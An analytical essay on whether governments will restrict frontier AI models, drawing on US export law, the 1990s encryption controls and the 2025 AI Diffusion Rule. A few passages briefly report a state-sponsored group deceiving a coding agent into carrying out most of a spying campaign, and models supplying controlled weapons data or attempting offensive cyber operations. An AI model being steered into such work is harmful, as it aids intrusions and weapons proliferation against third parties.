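# Whether any government will allow unrestricted use and export of frontier dual-use AI models

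## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. They are dual-use, meaning that they have both civilian uses and military, intelligence or criminal ones. For example, a model that helps a programmer find and repair a software flaw can also help an intruder exploit it. Governments have started to act on this. In June 2026 the United States barred foreigners from two models made by the American company Anthropic, then lifted the ban less than three weeks later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Business Standard's *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism* reports that China's Ministry of Commerce has met large technology companies to discuss export limits on their best models.

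Events like these have led to the prediction that no government will allow unrestricted use and export of frontier dual-use AI models. The prediction concerns what governments will do, so it can come true even if people get around a restriction or the restriction hurts the country that adopts it. Whether restrictions work and whether they are wise are separate questions that need their own evidence. Evidence is also needed on exactly what a government restricts, because "a model" can mean a file, an online service or the service's answers.

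### Four meanings of "unrestricted"

Whether the claim is true depends mostly on one word. It can mean any of the following:

- the no-conditions version: no government will allow the release of a frontier model with no conditions at all;
- the no-download version: no government will allow the public to download a frontier model freely;
- the no-equal-access version: no government will allow foreigners the same access as its own citizens;
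- the reserved-power version: every government will keep the power to intervene, whether or not it uses it.

The no-conditions version is nearly uninformative if ordinary law counts as a condition, because breaking into a bank's computers, for example, is a crime with or without an AI model. It is informative only if "conditions" means conditions on the model itself, such as a test before release or a limit on who may buy access.

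The no-download version concerns model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, given enough computing power, and can alter it. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a brief on Chinese AI, describes a range from models that nobody outside the developer can use to open-weight models, which anyone may download. Developers of open-weight models rarely publish the training data and code as well, so many people don't call these models "open source". With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and customers use the model over the internet, often through a programming interface (API).

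The no-equal-access version is ambiguous about which foreigners it covers, and its probability depends heavily on the answer. The Metaculus question *Will the US restrict transfer of trained AI models before 2026?*, open in early 2025, listed several levels of restriction. Forecasters gave 89% to a ban on transfers to some entities, 85% to a ban covering up to 99 countries, 10% to one covering 100 or more, and 5% to one covering everyone outside the United States who lacked a licence. The June 2026 order, which required a licence for every foreigner, resembled the 5% outcome but came half a year after the question's deadline.

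The reserved-power version of the claim is the easiest to satisfy. It requires officials to hold a power that they could use on the next model. The possibility of passing a new law is not enough, because a legislature can always do that. In 2024 the NTIA, the US Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications policy, advised the government to monitor open models and keep the capacity to respond quickly. It expressly left open the option to restrict the weights of some future models. A government that follows this advice restricts nothing today but still fits this version of the claim.

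All four versions are about governments. Companies restrict access too, but their restrictions are evidence about what a government will allow only if officials required them. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages as early as 2019. Since the June order ended, Washington has again let each company choose its foreign customers. Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* finds that companies choose differently, with Google permitting its services in Hong Kong and OpenAI restricting them there.

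### What counts as an export

An export control is a legal rule that forbids the transfer of an item or technology to foreign places or persons, or requires a licence for it. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the controls on dual-use exports under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS's *“Dual use” and other types of items subject to the EAR* defines dual-use items as those with civil applications as well as terrorist, military or mass-destruction ones. This definition does not include ordinary criminal uses. An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence; a further rule has to impose that requirement. BIS can impose it quickly, without first publishing a rule, by sending one company an "is-informed" letter stating that it now needs a licence for specified exports.

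These rules treat three ways of using a model very differently. Take an engineer in Toronto, a Canadian citizen.

If someone outside the United States downloads an open-weight model from an American company's public website, the download looks like an export, which BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines to include an "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States". But unclassified software counts as published if anyone can obtain it and is free to pass it on, and under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* most published software is not subject to the regulations. The person downloading the model needs no licence, and the company cannot take the copy back. If the company had instead privately sent that person the weights of a closed model, the exception would not apply and the transfer would be an export.

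Now suppose that she types a question into a closed model from her desk in Toronto. The weights stay in a data centre and only text comes back, so it is unclear whether anything has been exported. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes three things that a control might cover: the weights, the dangerous content that a model can produce, and any access to the running model. Weights fit export law best, but a control on them would not affect her because she never receives them. A control on all access would affect her, but American export controls have not traditionally covered foreign use of online software. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend them to remote access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also doubts that access is an export, and notes that BIS has classed cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

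The content of the answer is a separate problem. If the model gives the engineer design details for a controlled radar component, the text may be controlled technology, whoever or whatever wrote it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that the developer, which decides who gets access, would then be the exporter and could be liable even if a user had tricked the model. The engineer's nationality and location also matter. The law might let a Canadian in Canada receive the answer without a licence but forbid giving it to a Russian in Russia.

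Finally, suppose she takes a job in the developer's laboratory in the United States. Although nothing crosses a border, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, in her case Canada. Working on the weights themselves would probably involve such a release, but on the reading in Harvard Law Review, just asking the model questions probably would not. If she became a lawful permanent resident of the United States, she would no longer count as a foreign person.

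Oddly, the engineer's legal position is strongest when she takes the whole model home and much less certain when she only asks it a question. A government can therefore restrict one route and leave another wide open, and a single verdict of "restricted" or "unrestricted" would hide this difference.

### The argument for the claim

The argument begins with the military value of frontier AI models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a spying campaign, detected by Anthropic in September 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group deceived the company's coding agent into doing an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against roughly thirty organisations. On weapons, the Law Reform Institute asked models from four American developers plain questions, without tricks, and Just Security reports that every model produced information that would probably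 count as controlled military data in at least one category. Nobody built the items to check the answers, so the test showed that models will supply such information, but not whether it is accurate.

The next step in the argument is that states control things of this kind, which is generally true. Kolja Brockmann of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI describes the usual controls. States list items by technical specification and use "catch-all" clauses to cover unlisted items bound for weapons of mass destruction or for military use in a country under a UN arms embargo. These rules fit general-purpose models badly. Unlisted software is controlled if it was specially designed or modified for a controlled item, which is seldom true of a general-purpose model. Brockmann adds that controls wide enough to catch every transfer of such models would seriously disrupt trade and AI development.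 So although states have long controlled sensitive items, applying those controls to frontier models requires new rules or a bold reading of existing ones.

Governments must also have something they can control. A handful of firms make frontier models, nearly all of them in the United States and China, which Woodward and Rogoyski call the producer states. The two countries hold about 90 per cent of the computing power used to build and run such systems. A government that wants to stop a closed model can contact the company that makes it and has data centres within its reach. This step in the argument is strong for closed models but fails for weights that are already public.

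From motive, habit and means the argument concludes that governments will restrict. The conclusion needs one more premise, that security will outweigh trade and prestige in every producer state, and this is where most of the disagreement lies. There are four main objections:

- Developers lose control of weights once they publish them, as Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, stresses, so a government that acts late may have nothing left to restrict.
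- Blocking foreign customers will "redirect that demand toward competitors", in the words of The American Conservative's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*.
- The American exception for published software reflects the constitutional protection of speech, which may limit what the US government can lawfully forbid.
- A state that is behind gains from spreading its models, because open releases win its companies users and goodwill abroad and undercut the leader's prices.

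Copying is mainly an objection to how well controls work, and governments do pass laws that are only partly effective. The other three bear directly on the prediction because each gives a government a reason, or a legal duty, to restrict use or export.

### Who has predicted it

The closest forecast is in *Cut Off*, where the AI policy writer Anton Leicht wrote in May 2026 that access to frontier AI "will be scarce and selective". Leicht expects a new model to go first to the American security services, then to trusted partners (organisations allowed to use a model before the general public can, or when the public can't use it at all), and to everyone else some months later. Government is only one cause of this scarcity, along with developers' own fear of misuse and copying and a shortage of computing power. Leicht could therefore be right about scarcity even if no government restricted anything.

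Woodward and Rogoyski argue that Washington and Beijing have already shown "both the legal power and the political will" to choose who abroad gets access to frontier models. The newsletter Interconnects AI predicted in July 2026 that open-weight models well above the level of GPT-5.5 would be banned or indefinitely delayed within about six months, and called any such ban a big mistake. The Business Standard column says Chinese openness "will not last forever". None of these writers addresses every government and every kind of access.

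Some statements that sound like the prediction are recommendations. Rozenshtein reports that in June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted officials to be able to stop or discourage companies from releasing models that pose unacceptable risks. This argument for the reserved power does not show whether governments will adopt it.

The best-argued doubt concerns China. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) notes that observers have expected Beijing to force Chinese companies to close their models since DeepSeek released a strong open one in January 2025, yet the companies have kept releasing open models. Webster likens this to American political scientists' long wait for China to democratise, but still expects a crackdown if risks that China cannot otherwise reduce outweigh the economic and reputational gains from open releases.

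### What would refute it

The claim is about every government, so a single counterexample would disprove it. A good counterexample would be a state that has a frontier model and the legal power to restrict it, knows of its dangerous uses, and has made a settled decision not to restrict it.

Without the first condition, the test is too easy to pass, because a country with no frontier developer gives up little by promising openness. A harder case for the condition about legal power would be an American court ruling that the Constitution protects the publication of weights. Free downloads would then continue even though the government had not chosen to allow them. The ruling would be poor evidence about what governments want, but it would count heavily against the reserved-power version of the claim.

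China comes nearest to meeting the test. Webster has no doubt that Beijing could stop its companies from releasing weights, and infers that officials did not see an unacceptable risk in recent open models such as Kimi K3. There is also some knowledge of the danger, since a joint American and British assessment found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. It is less clear whether these are frontier models, because the usual estimate puts the best open Chinese models about six months behind the leading American ones. If that counts as "near the frontier", there is already a case of free download that no government stopped; otherwise, the version of the claim that says no government will allow free download is still untested.

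A government that has not restricted its frontier models has not necessarily decided to allow them. It may still be deciding, or it may be content to let a more advanced rival face the dangers first. In Webster's judgement, the Chinese government "has not yet decided precisely how it will strike a balance" between openness and control. A decision to allow the models would mean that a government had considered the danger and accepted it, but it could still set conditions. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that powerful open models should be "permitted by default", with restrictions only for unacceptable risks that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. If a government adopted this rule and then allowed the open release of a frontier model, it would refute the no-download version of the claim but not the reserved-power version, because it could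 still restrict models that posed such risks.

A defender of the claim can always reply that a decision is not settled yet, which could make the claim impossible to disprove. A reasonable sign that a decision is settled would be a stated policy of allowing release that stays in place after a serious warning. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes a fictional case in which a Chinese company releases a model as good at finding security flaws as Anthropic's Mythos and puts the weights online within hours. The release alone would show only that Beijing had not stopped it. If officials then studied the consequences, announced that such releases could continue, and allowed the next model out on the same terms, the no-download version of the claim would be false.

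## Encryption in the 1990s, when export controls gave way

In January 2000, after decades of treating strong encryption as a weapon, the United States let companies sell it to private buyers in almost every country and let programmers publish it online. Encryption software makes a message unreadable to anyone without the right key. It protects card payments and private letters, but it can also hide the plans of a foreign army or a drug gang. The decision is the obvious counterexample to the prediction about frontier AI, but how good a counterexample it is depends on which controls remained after the change and how closely frontier models resemble encryption.

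### Why encryption counted as a weapon

American intelligence agencies rely on intercepting foreign communications, which encryption can make useless to them. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study for Congress, identified two purposes of the export controls. Officials wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption, though they accepted that they could not prevent it for ever. They also wanted to see what companies were building, which companies had to disclose when they applied for a licence.

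Encryption was on the US Munitions List, which covers items "inherently military in character", so exporters needed the State Department's approval. The department could take as long as it liked and refuse on very general grounds, and no court could review its decision.

The most important exception depended on key length. A key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys that an eavesdropper may have to try. From 1992, companies could export mass-market software with 40-bit keys under the Commerce Department's lighter rules. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a 40-bit key in eight days on a single $83,000 graphics computer, which would have needed 15 days to try every value. For a 56-bit key, the length in the US government's own civilian standard, the same machine would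 have needed about 2,700 years. The National Research Council could find no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise.

The controls always had exceptions. Foreign banks could buy encryption of any strength for money transactions, and foreign branches of American companies could usually get a licence. People inside the United States could legally buy any encryption they wanted, but many of them also got weak encryption because companies disliked maintaining two versions of a product. Netscape sold a web browser with strong encryption in shops, but far more Americans used the version from its website, which had to be weaker because foreigners could download it too.

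### How PGP spread abroad

In June 1991 an American programmer, Philip Zimmermann, released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program that encrypted email far more strongly than the export rules allowed. Zimmermann (2001), in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary*, recalls sending it to two friends. One posted it to Peacenet, an internet provider that political activists worldwide could reach. The other posted it to Usenet, a worldwide network of discussion groups, and marked the posting "US only" at Zimmermann's request. The label could not block access from abroad, and people in other countries soon had the program. By September 1992 volunteers had helped produce a second version in ten foreign languages, according to Zimmermann (2021), in *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*.

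Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years. In January 1996 they wrote to his lawyer that they would not prosecute, and Dubois (1996) made the letter public in *News Release*. IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* reports that the prosecutors declined to give reasons and warned against reading a policy into the decision. No court ever ruled on whether posting PGP to Usenet was an illegal export.

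Zimmermann also exploited a gap in the rules, which required a licence to export encryption code on a floppy disk but not on paper. The government had already let a book containing encryption code leave the country, so he had PGP's code printed as a book that a computer could scan. He expected that officials would find it politically difficult to ban a book that anyone could find in a library. People outside the United States later scanned a printed edition and rebuilt the program from it.

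### Bernstein and code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, a paper about it, and instructions in English. The State Department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that all three needed an export licence. Bernstein sued in 1995, arguing that the licence requirement violated the constitutional right to free speech.

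In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of the three judges on a Ninth Circuit panel found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. Source code is the text that programmers write and read before a computer translates it into machine instructions. The government argued that it controlled the code only because of what the code could do. The majority responded that speech does not lose its protection just because it also has a function.

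A rule that requires permission before publication is a "prior restraint", which American courts accept only with strict safeguards. The encryption rules had few such safeguards. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy. There was no deadline for deciding an application that reached the President, and an applicant who lost could not go to court.

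The majority called its holding narrow. It did not decide that all software is speech, and it expressed no opinion on object code, the form of a program that a computer runs directly. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a tool, because most people who want encryption code want to encrypt messages, not discuss ideas. A district court in Ohio had reasoned the same way in *Junger v. Daley* in 1998. Another appeals court reversed that decision in April 2000, holding that the Constitution protects source code, but did not decide whether the export rules were lawful.

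The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that the Ninth Circuit withdrew its 1999 opinion in the case and agreed to rehear it before a larger panel. People often cite the withdrawn opinion as having settled that code is speech. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing, and the court sent the case back to the trial judge. Bernstein challenged the new rules as well and lost in 2003 for lack of standing, meaning he had not shown the kind of injury that would entitle him to sue.

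Even if the opinion had survived, it would apply poorly to model weights. Snuffle's source code filled fewer than four printed pages, and another cryptographer could read it to learn how the method worked. A frontier model's weights are billions or trillions of numbers that nobody can read in this way. They are closer to object code, and the majority did not decide whether object code was protected. A court could still protect the publication of weights, but it would need a further argument.

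### What the government gave up and what it kept

The government first sought a compromise. In 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which would strongly encrypt telephone calls but let the police obtain a spare key. According to the National Research Council, nearly all the written comments from the public opposed the idea, and the government adopted it only as a voluntary standard. In 1996 the Council's committee advised making 56-bit products easy to export. Tech Monitor reported that the committee warned strict controls would invite foreign competitors to meet the demand that American companies could not.

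In November 1996 President Clinton moved non-military encryption from the State Department's export control list to the Commerce Department's. The White House (1996) cited encryption's wide legitimate use and the market's value to the American economy. Much of the old strictness remained. In *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, Clinton (1996) declared that exports could do harm even where foreign companies sold comparable products. The Commerce Department also refused to apply its exception for published software, which now covers downloadable model weights, to encryption code in electronic form. Officials can therefore remove this kind of exception for one type of software.

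The department did allow exports with 56-bit keys, but with conditions. *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List to the Commerce Control* (1996), from the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS), required a company to commit to developing or selling products that officials with legal authority could decrypt without the user's knowledge. The permission would end after two years, and the company had to renew it every six months by showing progress.

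This scheme gave way to a much more liberal one, which the White House announced in September 1999. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), companies could export encryption with keys of any length to private buyers. The following controls remained:

- Companies had to submit most new products to the Bureau for a technical review and classification. They could begin selling to private buyers 30 days after a complete request unless the Bureau told them otherwise.
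- People who published source code without charging a fee needed no review, but they had to notify the Bureau of its internet address, or send a copy, by the time of publication. An email was enough.
- Sales to foreign governments needed a licence, except for widely available retail products.
- Exporters of some products had to report their sales afterwards.
- Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria remained under embargo, as did Serbia and the parts of Afghanistan under Taliban control.

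The embargo had a large practical gap, because someone who posted source code on a public website was not presumed to know of a forbidden export, even though people in Iran could download it. In October 2000 a further rule (Federal Register, 2000) ended the 30-day wait and the special treatment of government buyers for the European Union and eight other countries, including Japan and Australia. Encryption still stayed on the control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions and Clarifications to Encryption Controls in the Export Administration Regulations* (2002) amended the rules again to match the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among exporting states on what to control.

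The no-download version of the prediction would have been false for encryption. The US government had argued for years that the dangers were serious, yet it let people publish strong encryption for anyone in the world to copy. The other versions would have held, because some conditions remained (though one required only an email), people in embargoed countries did not have equal legal access, and officials kept both the list and the power to tighten it. The case is strong evidence against predicting a ban, but much weaker evidence that governments will accept "unrestricted" export.

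It is hard to say which pressure mattered most. The Bureau presented the new policy as good for privacy, electronic commerce and security. The Ninth Circuit's ruling came four months before the White House announcement and may have hastened it, but companies had been complaining about lost sales for much longer.

### How far frontier models resemble encryption

AI models most resemble encryption software in how they can be copied, at least when their weights are open. The National Research Council observed that one program taken abroad could yield an unlimited number of perfect copies. The same is true of published weights, but to copy a closed model, an outsider would first have to steal its weights.

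Encryption had many suppliers, whereas only a handful of companies make frontier AI models. By March 1996, a survey by the company Trusted Information Systems had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide, and a good graduate student could write a new one. Market concentration still mattered in the 1990s, because American companies accounted for more than half of the world's information technology sales and few foreign companies built encryption into ordinary office software. The National Research Council judged that export controls therefore slowed the use of encryption abroad, although it was hard to tell by how much because most Americans did not use encryption either.

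An ordinary personal computer could run PGP, whereas training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialised chips, which are concentrated in the United States and China. Running a trained model takes fewer chips, and free tools let people run small, compressed models at home, as Gomes notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). The largest open models are still too large for a home computer. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would take up about 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. A government that can no longer control who has such a model may still have some influence over who can run it at scale.

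There was also an unusually good argument that encryption made everyone safer. The National Research Council wanted policy to "promote and encourage the widespread use of cryptography" for individuals, businesses and the government itself. The main drawback of releasing it was that officials could read fewer messages. Frontier models help attackers as well as defenders. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British government finding from March 2026 that the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company's network, for about £65 per full attempt. Releasing such a model helps attackers break into networks, which PGP never did, though defenders also lose the model's help if it is withheld.

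Finally, nobody in the 1990s, including export officials, could recall PGP or turn it off. A company can turn off a closed model it runs, and Anthropic did so for every customer in June 2026 because it could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones.

Whether export controls on encryption failed depends on whom a government was trying to stop. They did not stop major powers, which wrote their own encryption, or determined individuals, who could download it. For some years they did hold back ordinary buyers, who wanted a reliable product from a well-known company. Some people conclude from PGP that controls on software always fail, which is too strong even for encryption. Gomes makes a related argument that no single country's restrictions are likely to contain open-weight models, because they are so easy to copy.

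Encryption may have been an easy case for openness, because it took few resources to write, ran on any computer and mostly protected its users. Closed models share few of those features, so the loosening of export controls in 2000 seems to give little reason to expect governments to give up control of them. For published weights, encryption is a much better guide to whether a restriction would hold. It is a poorer guide to whether a government would try one, because a frontier model could do more harm and officials have more reason to act before publication.

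### Satellite navigation and the power to deny

The United States relaxed control of another dual-use technology, the Global Positioning System (GPS), in the same year. GPS began as a military system, and the government deliberately degraded the civilian signal, so that a user's position could be wrong by as much as 100 metres. President Clinton ended this in May 2000, but the government kept the ability to deny the signal in a particular region, much as it kept encryption on the control list.

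Other powers did not want to depend on American permission. Russia already had its own Soviet-era system, GLONASS, and China launched the first satellites of its BeiDou system later in 2000. The European Commission had proposed a European system, Galileo, in 1999. Europe went ahead with it even after the civilian GPS signal improved, which suggests that accuracy was not its only concern. It also had commercial ambitions and wanted a service that Washington could not switch off. Even allies may pay to build their own system if another country can cut off their access, however rarely it does so.

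The June 2026 order raised a similar worry about AI, since businesses and governments in allied countries lost a service without warning or any contractual remedy. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that such countries negotiate guarantees of access, pool their resources regionally and keep open-weight models in reserve. Copying Galileo would be difficult, because Europe took about 17 years to get from the proposal to the first public services, even with a fairly stable target, while the cost of building a leading AI model is growing by a factor of two to three and a half each year. Most allies could reduce their dependence more quickly by downloading someone else's model, and the best downloadable models are currently Chinese.

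## The US rule on model weights, 2025 to 2026

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration put the weights of AI models on the US export control list for the first time. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, mostly concerned the chips that train and run AI models, but it also created a new category, 4E091, for the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. The rule is still useful for testing the prediction because officials had to specify exactly which models they wanted to control and explain why they left others alone.

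### Why BIS listed weights

BIS feared that advanced models would strengthen hostile armies and intelligence services, help people without expert training make chemical or biological weapons, support cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. Officials concentrated on weights because they are the hardest part of a model to obtain. Producing them takes thousands of advanced chips and several months, whereas developers often publish a model's basic design, or rivals can work it out. Anyone who holds the weights can also remove a developer's safeguards more easily, and a single leak could be impossible to undo.

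BIS also saw reasons to limit its controls. American developers may need to store their models in foreign data centres to serve customers abroad well, and foreign companies may find valuable uses that American ones miss. The rule therefore didn't restrict online access, and as far as BIS was concerned, customers in any country could keep using even the most advanced models through apps and APIs.

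### What 4E091 covered

To fall into the category, a model had to be trained with at least 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion). A single Nvidia H100, a leading chip of the time, would need more than 3,000 years to perform that many. China's later draft controls use the same figure. BIS chose computation as a rough measure of a model's ability and said it would consider better measures. It set the threshold no lower because companies already stored weaker models all over the world and foreign developers supplied them too. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), BIS believed that no existing model met the conditions yet, so the control was aimed at the next generation.

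BIS applied the rule only to closed models, meaning those whose weights had not been published. A company could also train an open-weight model further and keep the result private without coming under the rule, provided the extra training stayed below a limit.

A closed model could also drop out of the category as open models improved. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if a more powerful one was free. Call the operations used to train a closed model C. Call N the number of operations needed to train a model as capable, on widely used benchmarks, as the best published one. The closed model was in the category only if

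C ≥ 10^26 and C ≥ N.

If a newly published model had raised N to 3 × 10^26, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would no longer have needed a licence. The limit on extra training was 2 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of N, whichever was higher. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that since January 2026 the best open models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on average. If BIS had enforced the rule, many closed models might have stayed in the category for only a few months.

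The formula had a weakness because N measures computation rather than ability. If a developer publishes a model that matches the best closed ones but took much less computation to train, N can stay below 10^26. On a literal reading, a closed model of the same ability trained with more computation would then still need a licence, even though anyone could download its equal. According to The Diplomat, the open model that DeepSeek released within days of the rule's announcement performed about as well as the leading models after far less computation.

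BIS also claimed authority over some weights produced outside the United States. It used a "foreign direct product rule", which extends American export law to certain goods that foreigners make with American technology. BIS treated a data centre as a plant and the controlled chips in it as a major component, so weights trained there were the plant's product. For example, if a French company had trained a closed model in Paris with 2 × 10^26 operations on chips subject to US controls, it would have needed American permission to send the weights to an Indian company. Some further training on uncontrolled chips would not have removed this requirement.

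### The same model in Britain, India and China

The rule divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close US partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, had the easiest access. Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, had the most restricted access. All other countries, including India, Israel, Singapore and 17 of the European Union's 27 members, fell in between.

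Now suppose that an American developer had a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and more capable than any published one. The outcome would have depended on who wanted it and how:

| Recipient | In Britain | In India | In China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A local company that wants the weights | No licence, if security is adequate | Licence needed, normally refused | Licence needed, normally refused |
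| A British company that wants the weights in its data centre there | No licence, if security is adequate | No licence, if security is adequate | Licence needed, normally refused |
| A customer who uses the model online | No new restriction | No new restriction | No new restriction |
| Anyone, if the developer publishes the weights | No licence | No licence | No licence |

According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the security conditions covered chip and data protection, AI-specific cybersecurity, and personnel security. An Indian company seeking the weights was in much the same position as a Chinese one. India's advantage was that American, British and other favoured companies could keep the model in Indian data centres.

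The new licence requirement also did not apply to foreign staff at American companies or at companies from the 18 partners. A Chinese citizen employed by a laboratory in California could therefore have worked on weights that the laboratory could not have sent to a company in Delhi.

### Why published weights needed no licence

The developer needed permission to send its weights to one company in India but not to publish them worldwide, because the Export Administration Regulations don't cover most published software. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* gives this as the reason that 4E091, a new category within those regulations, doesn't cover open-weight models.

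The exclusion makes practical sense, since a licence requirement cannot keep model weights from one country when anyone can download them from a public website. It also avoids the free-speech problem that Bernstein took to court. But BIS can narrow the exclusion, as the Commerce Department did for encryption. The AI Diffusion Rule reprinted a note that the government controls encryption software for "its functional capacity" and not for any informational value. BIS could try to write a similar note for model weights, though a developer would probably sue.

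BIS also gave reasons beyond the legal position. It wrote that it knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations and that the best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones. It added that open weights helped small companies and let independent researchers study the models' dangers and develop defences. BIS concluded that "for now" these benefits outweighed the risks, and promised to keep watching. This is a rare case of a government considering the danger of weapons and cyberattacks and still letting people publish weights. It is not strong evidence against the no-download version of the claim, because BIS thought the open models of the time were not at the frontier.

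The rule made it easier for a developer to publish its model's weights to everyone at once than to get some kinds of outside scrutiny first. Publishing the weights needed no licence, however much computation the model had taken to train. But if the developer first sent them privately to an Indian university for safety testing, it would be exporting a closed model, and BIS would normally refuse a licence. The same problem would arise if the developer offered the download only to approved users who promised not to pass it on, because the weights would not count as published.

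### Objections and withdrawal

BIS invited comments until May 2025 and received 67, according to the Federal Register. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes protests from industry and from US partners and allies. Much of the dispute was over chips. The rule gave each country in the middle group a basic allocation of advanced chips until the end of 2027, though approved companies could get more. The Diplomat put this allocation at about 50,000 leading Nvidia chips, half the number Elon Musk's company xAI had in a single data centre.

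The article in The Diplomat argued that the rule would split the world into a few countries that could build frontier models and a large majority that could not. It predicted that many excluded countries would turn to China once Chinese chips improved. BIS had been fairly open about the limits, writing that its licensing policy would let these countries develop "any AI models short of the frontier".

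The same article claimed that DeepSeek had already made the limits unworkable by training its model on just over 2,000 chips. DeepSeek's success gave good reason to doubt that chip quotas would keep other countries a generation behind, but it is less relevant to 4E091, which never covered open models. The article also objected that existing models can already be misused, whether or not the rest of the world is one step behind. BIS's answer, in effect, was that a delay would give officials time to understand each new generation and develop safeguards before its weights spread. That argument is reasonable if the delay is long enough for them to do so.

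Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that BIS told its officials that month not to enforce the rule, and said it would formally rescind and replace it. The formal rescission took another 18 months. In the meantime, 4E091 stayed in the regulations but had no practical effect. When the US government barred foreigners from two Anthropic models in June 2026, it did so by a letter to the company.

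### Controls on chips instead

The replacement took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written it. BIS now uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean what most people call AI, not only systems cleverer than any human. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes a definition under which software that recommends products to shoppers is an "SI tool".

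The new rule abolished the three groups of countries, the 4E091 category for model weights, and the American claim over weights trained abroad, according to the National Law Review (2026). BIS did not replace 4E091 with another category. It focused instead on companies that rent advanced chips because they are not allowed to buy them. For example, a Chinese company can rent computing power in Malaysia without importing anything.

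A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any foreign country if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) to companies from China or other embargoed countries. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. At 40 per cent of their top speed, these would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The limit is therefore far below what a company needs to train a frontier model in a few months, and well below the 2,000 or so chips that DeepSeek used.

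Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work among data centres that function as one. They also need permission to start renting out their existing chips to Chinese companies above the limit. Those that were already doing so must obtain a licence by mid-February 2027 to continue. The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American-owned companies that meet reporting duties. Holland & Knight add that a similar requirement applies to the United Arab Emirates.

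BIS counts computing power that a data centre rents to a company from another country if that company uses it to train models for a Chinese company or to provide models to one. A Singaporean firm that ran a model on rented chips in Malaysia and sold access to a Chinese customer could therefore bring the data centre under the rule. This provision comes close to controlling models and is the nearest thing to a replacement for 4E091, but it is a condition on the supply of chips and applies regardless of how capable the model is.

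The US has also loosened some of its chip controls. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of some chips to China.

### What the government can still do

In late 2026 the United States has no standing control that specifically lists model weights. An American developer could send the weights of a closed frontier model to an ordinary company in India without the licence that 4E091 would have required, although rules against particular buyers and military uses still apply. This counts somewhat against the no-equal-access version of the claim. The lack of a control may make little difference in practice, because developers rarely want to send the weights of their best closed models to anyone.

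BIS can still restrict model weights after the repeal. It issued the repealed control, 4E091, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which remains in force, and it could list weights again without asking Congress. It could also act quickly, since both the January 2025 rule and its replacement took legal effect before the public had commented, although BIS gave companies four months to comply with the earlier one. The claim therefore holds for the United States if it means that the government keeps the power to restrict model weights, even though it dropped the only control on weights it had ever listed.

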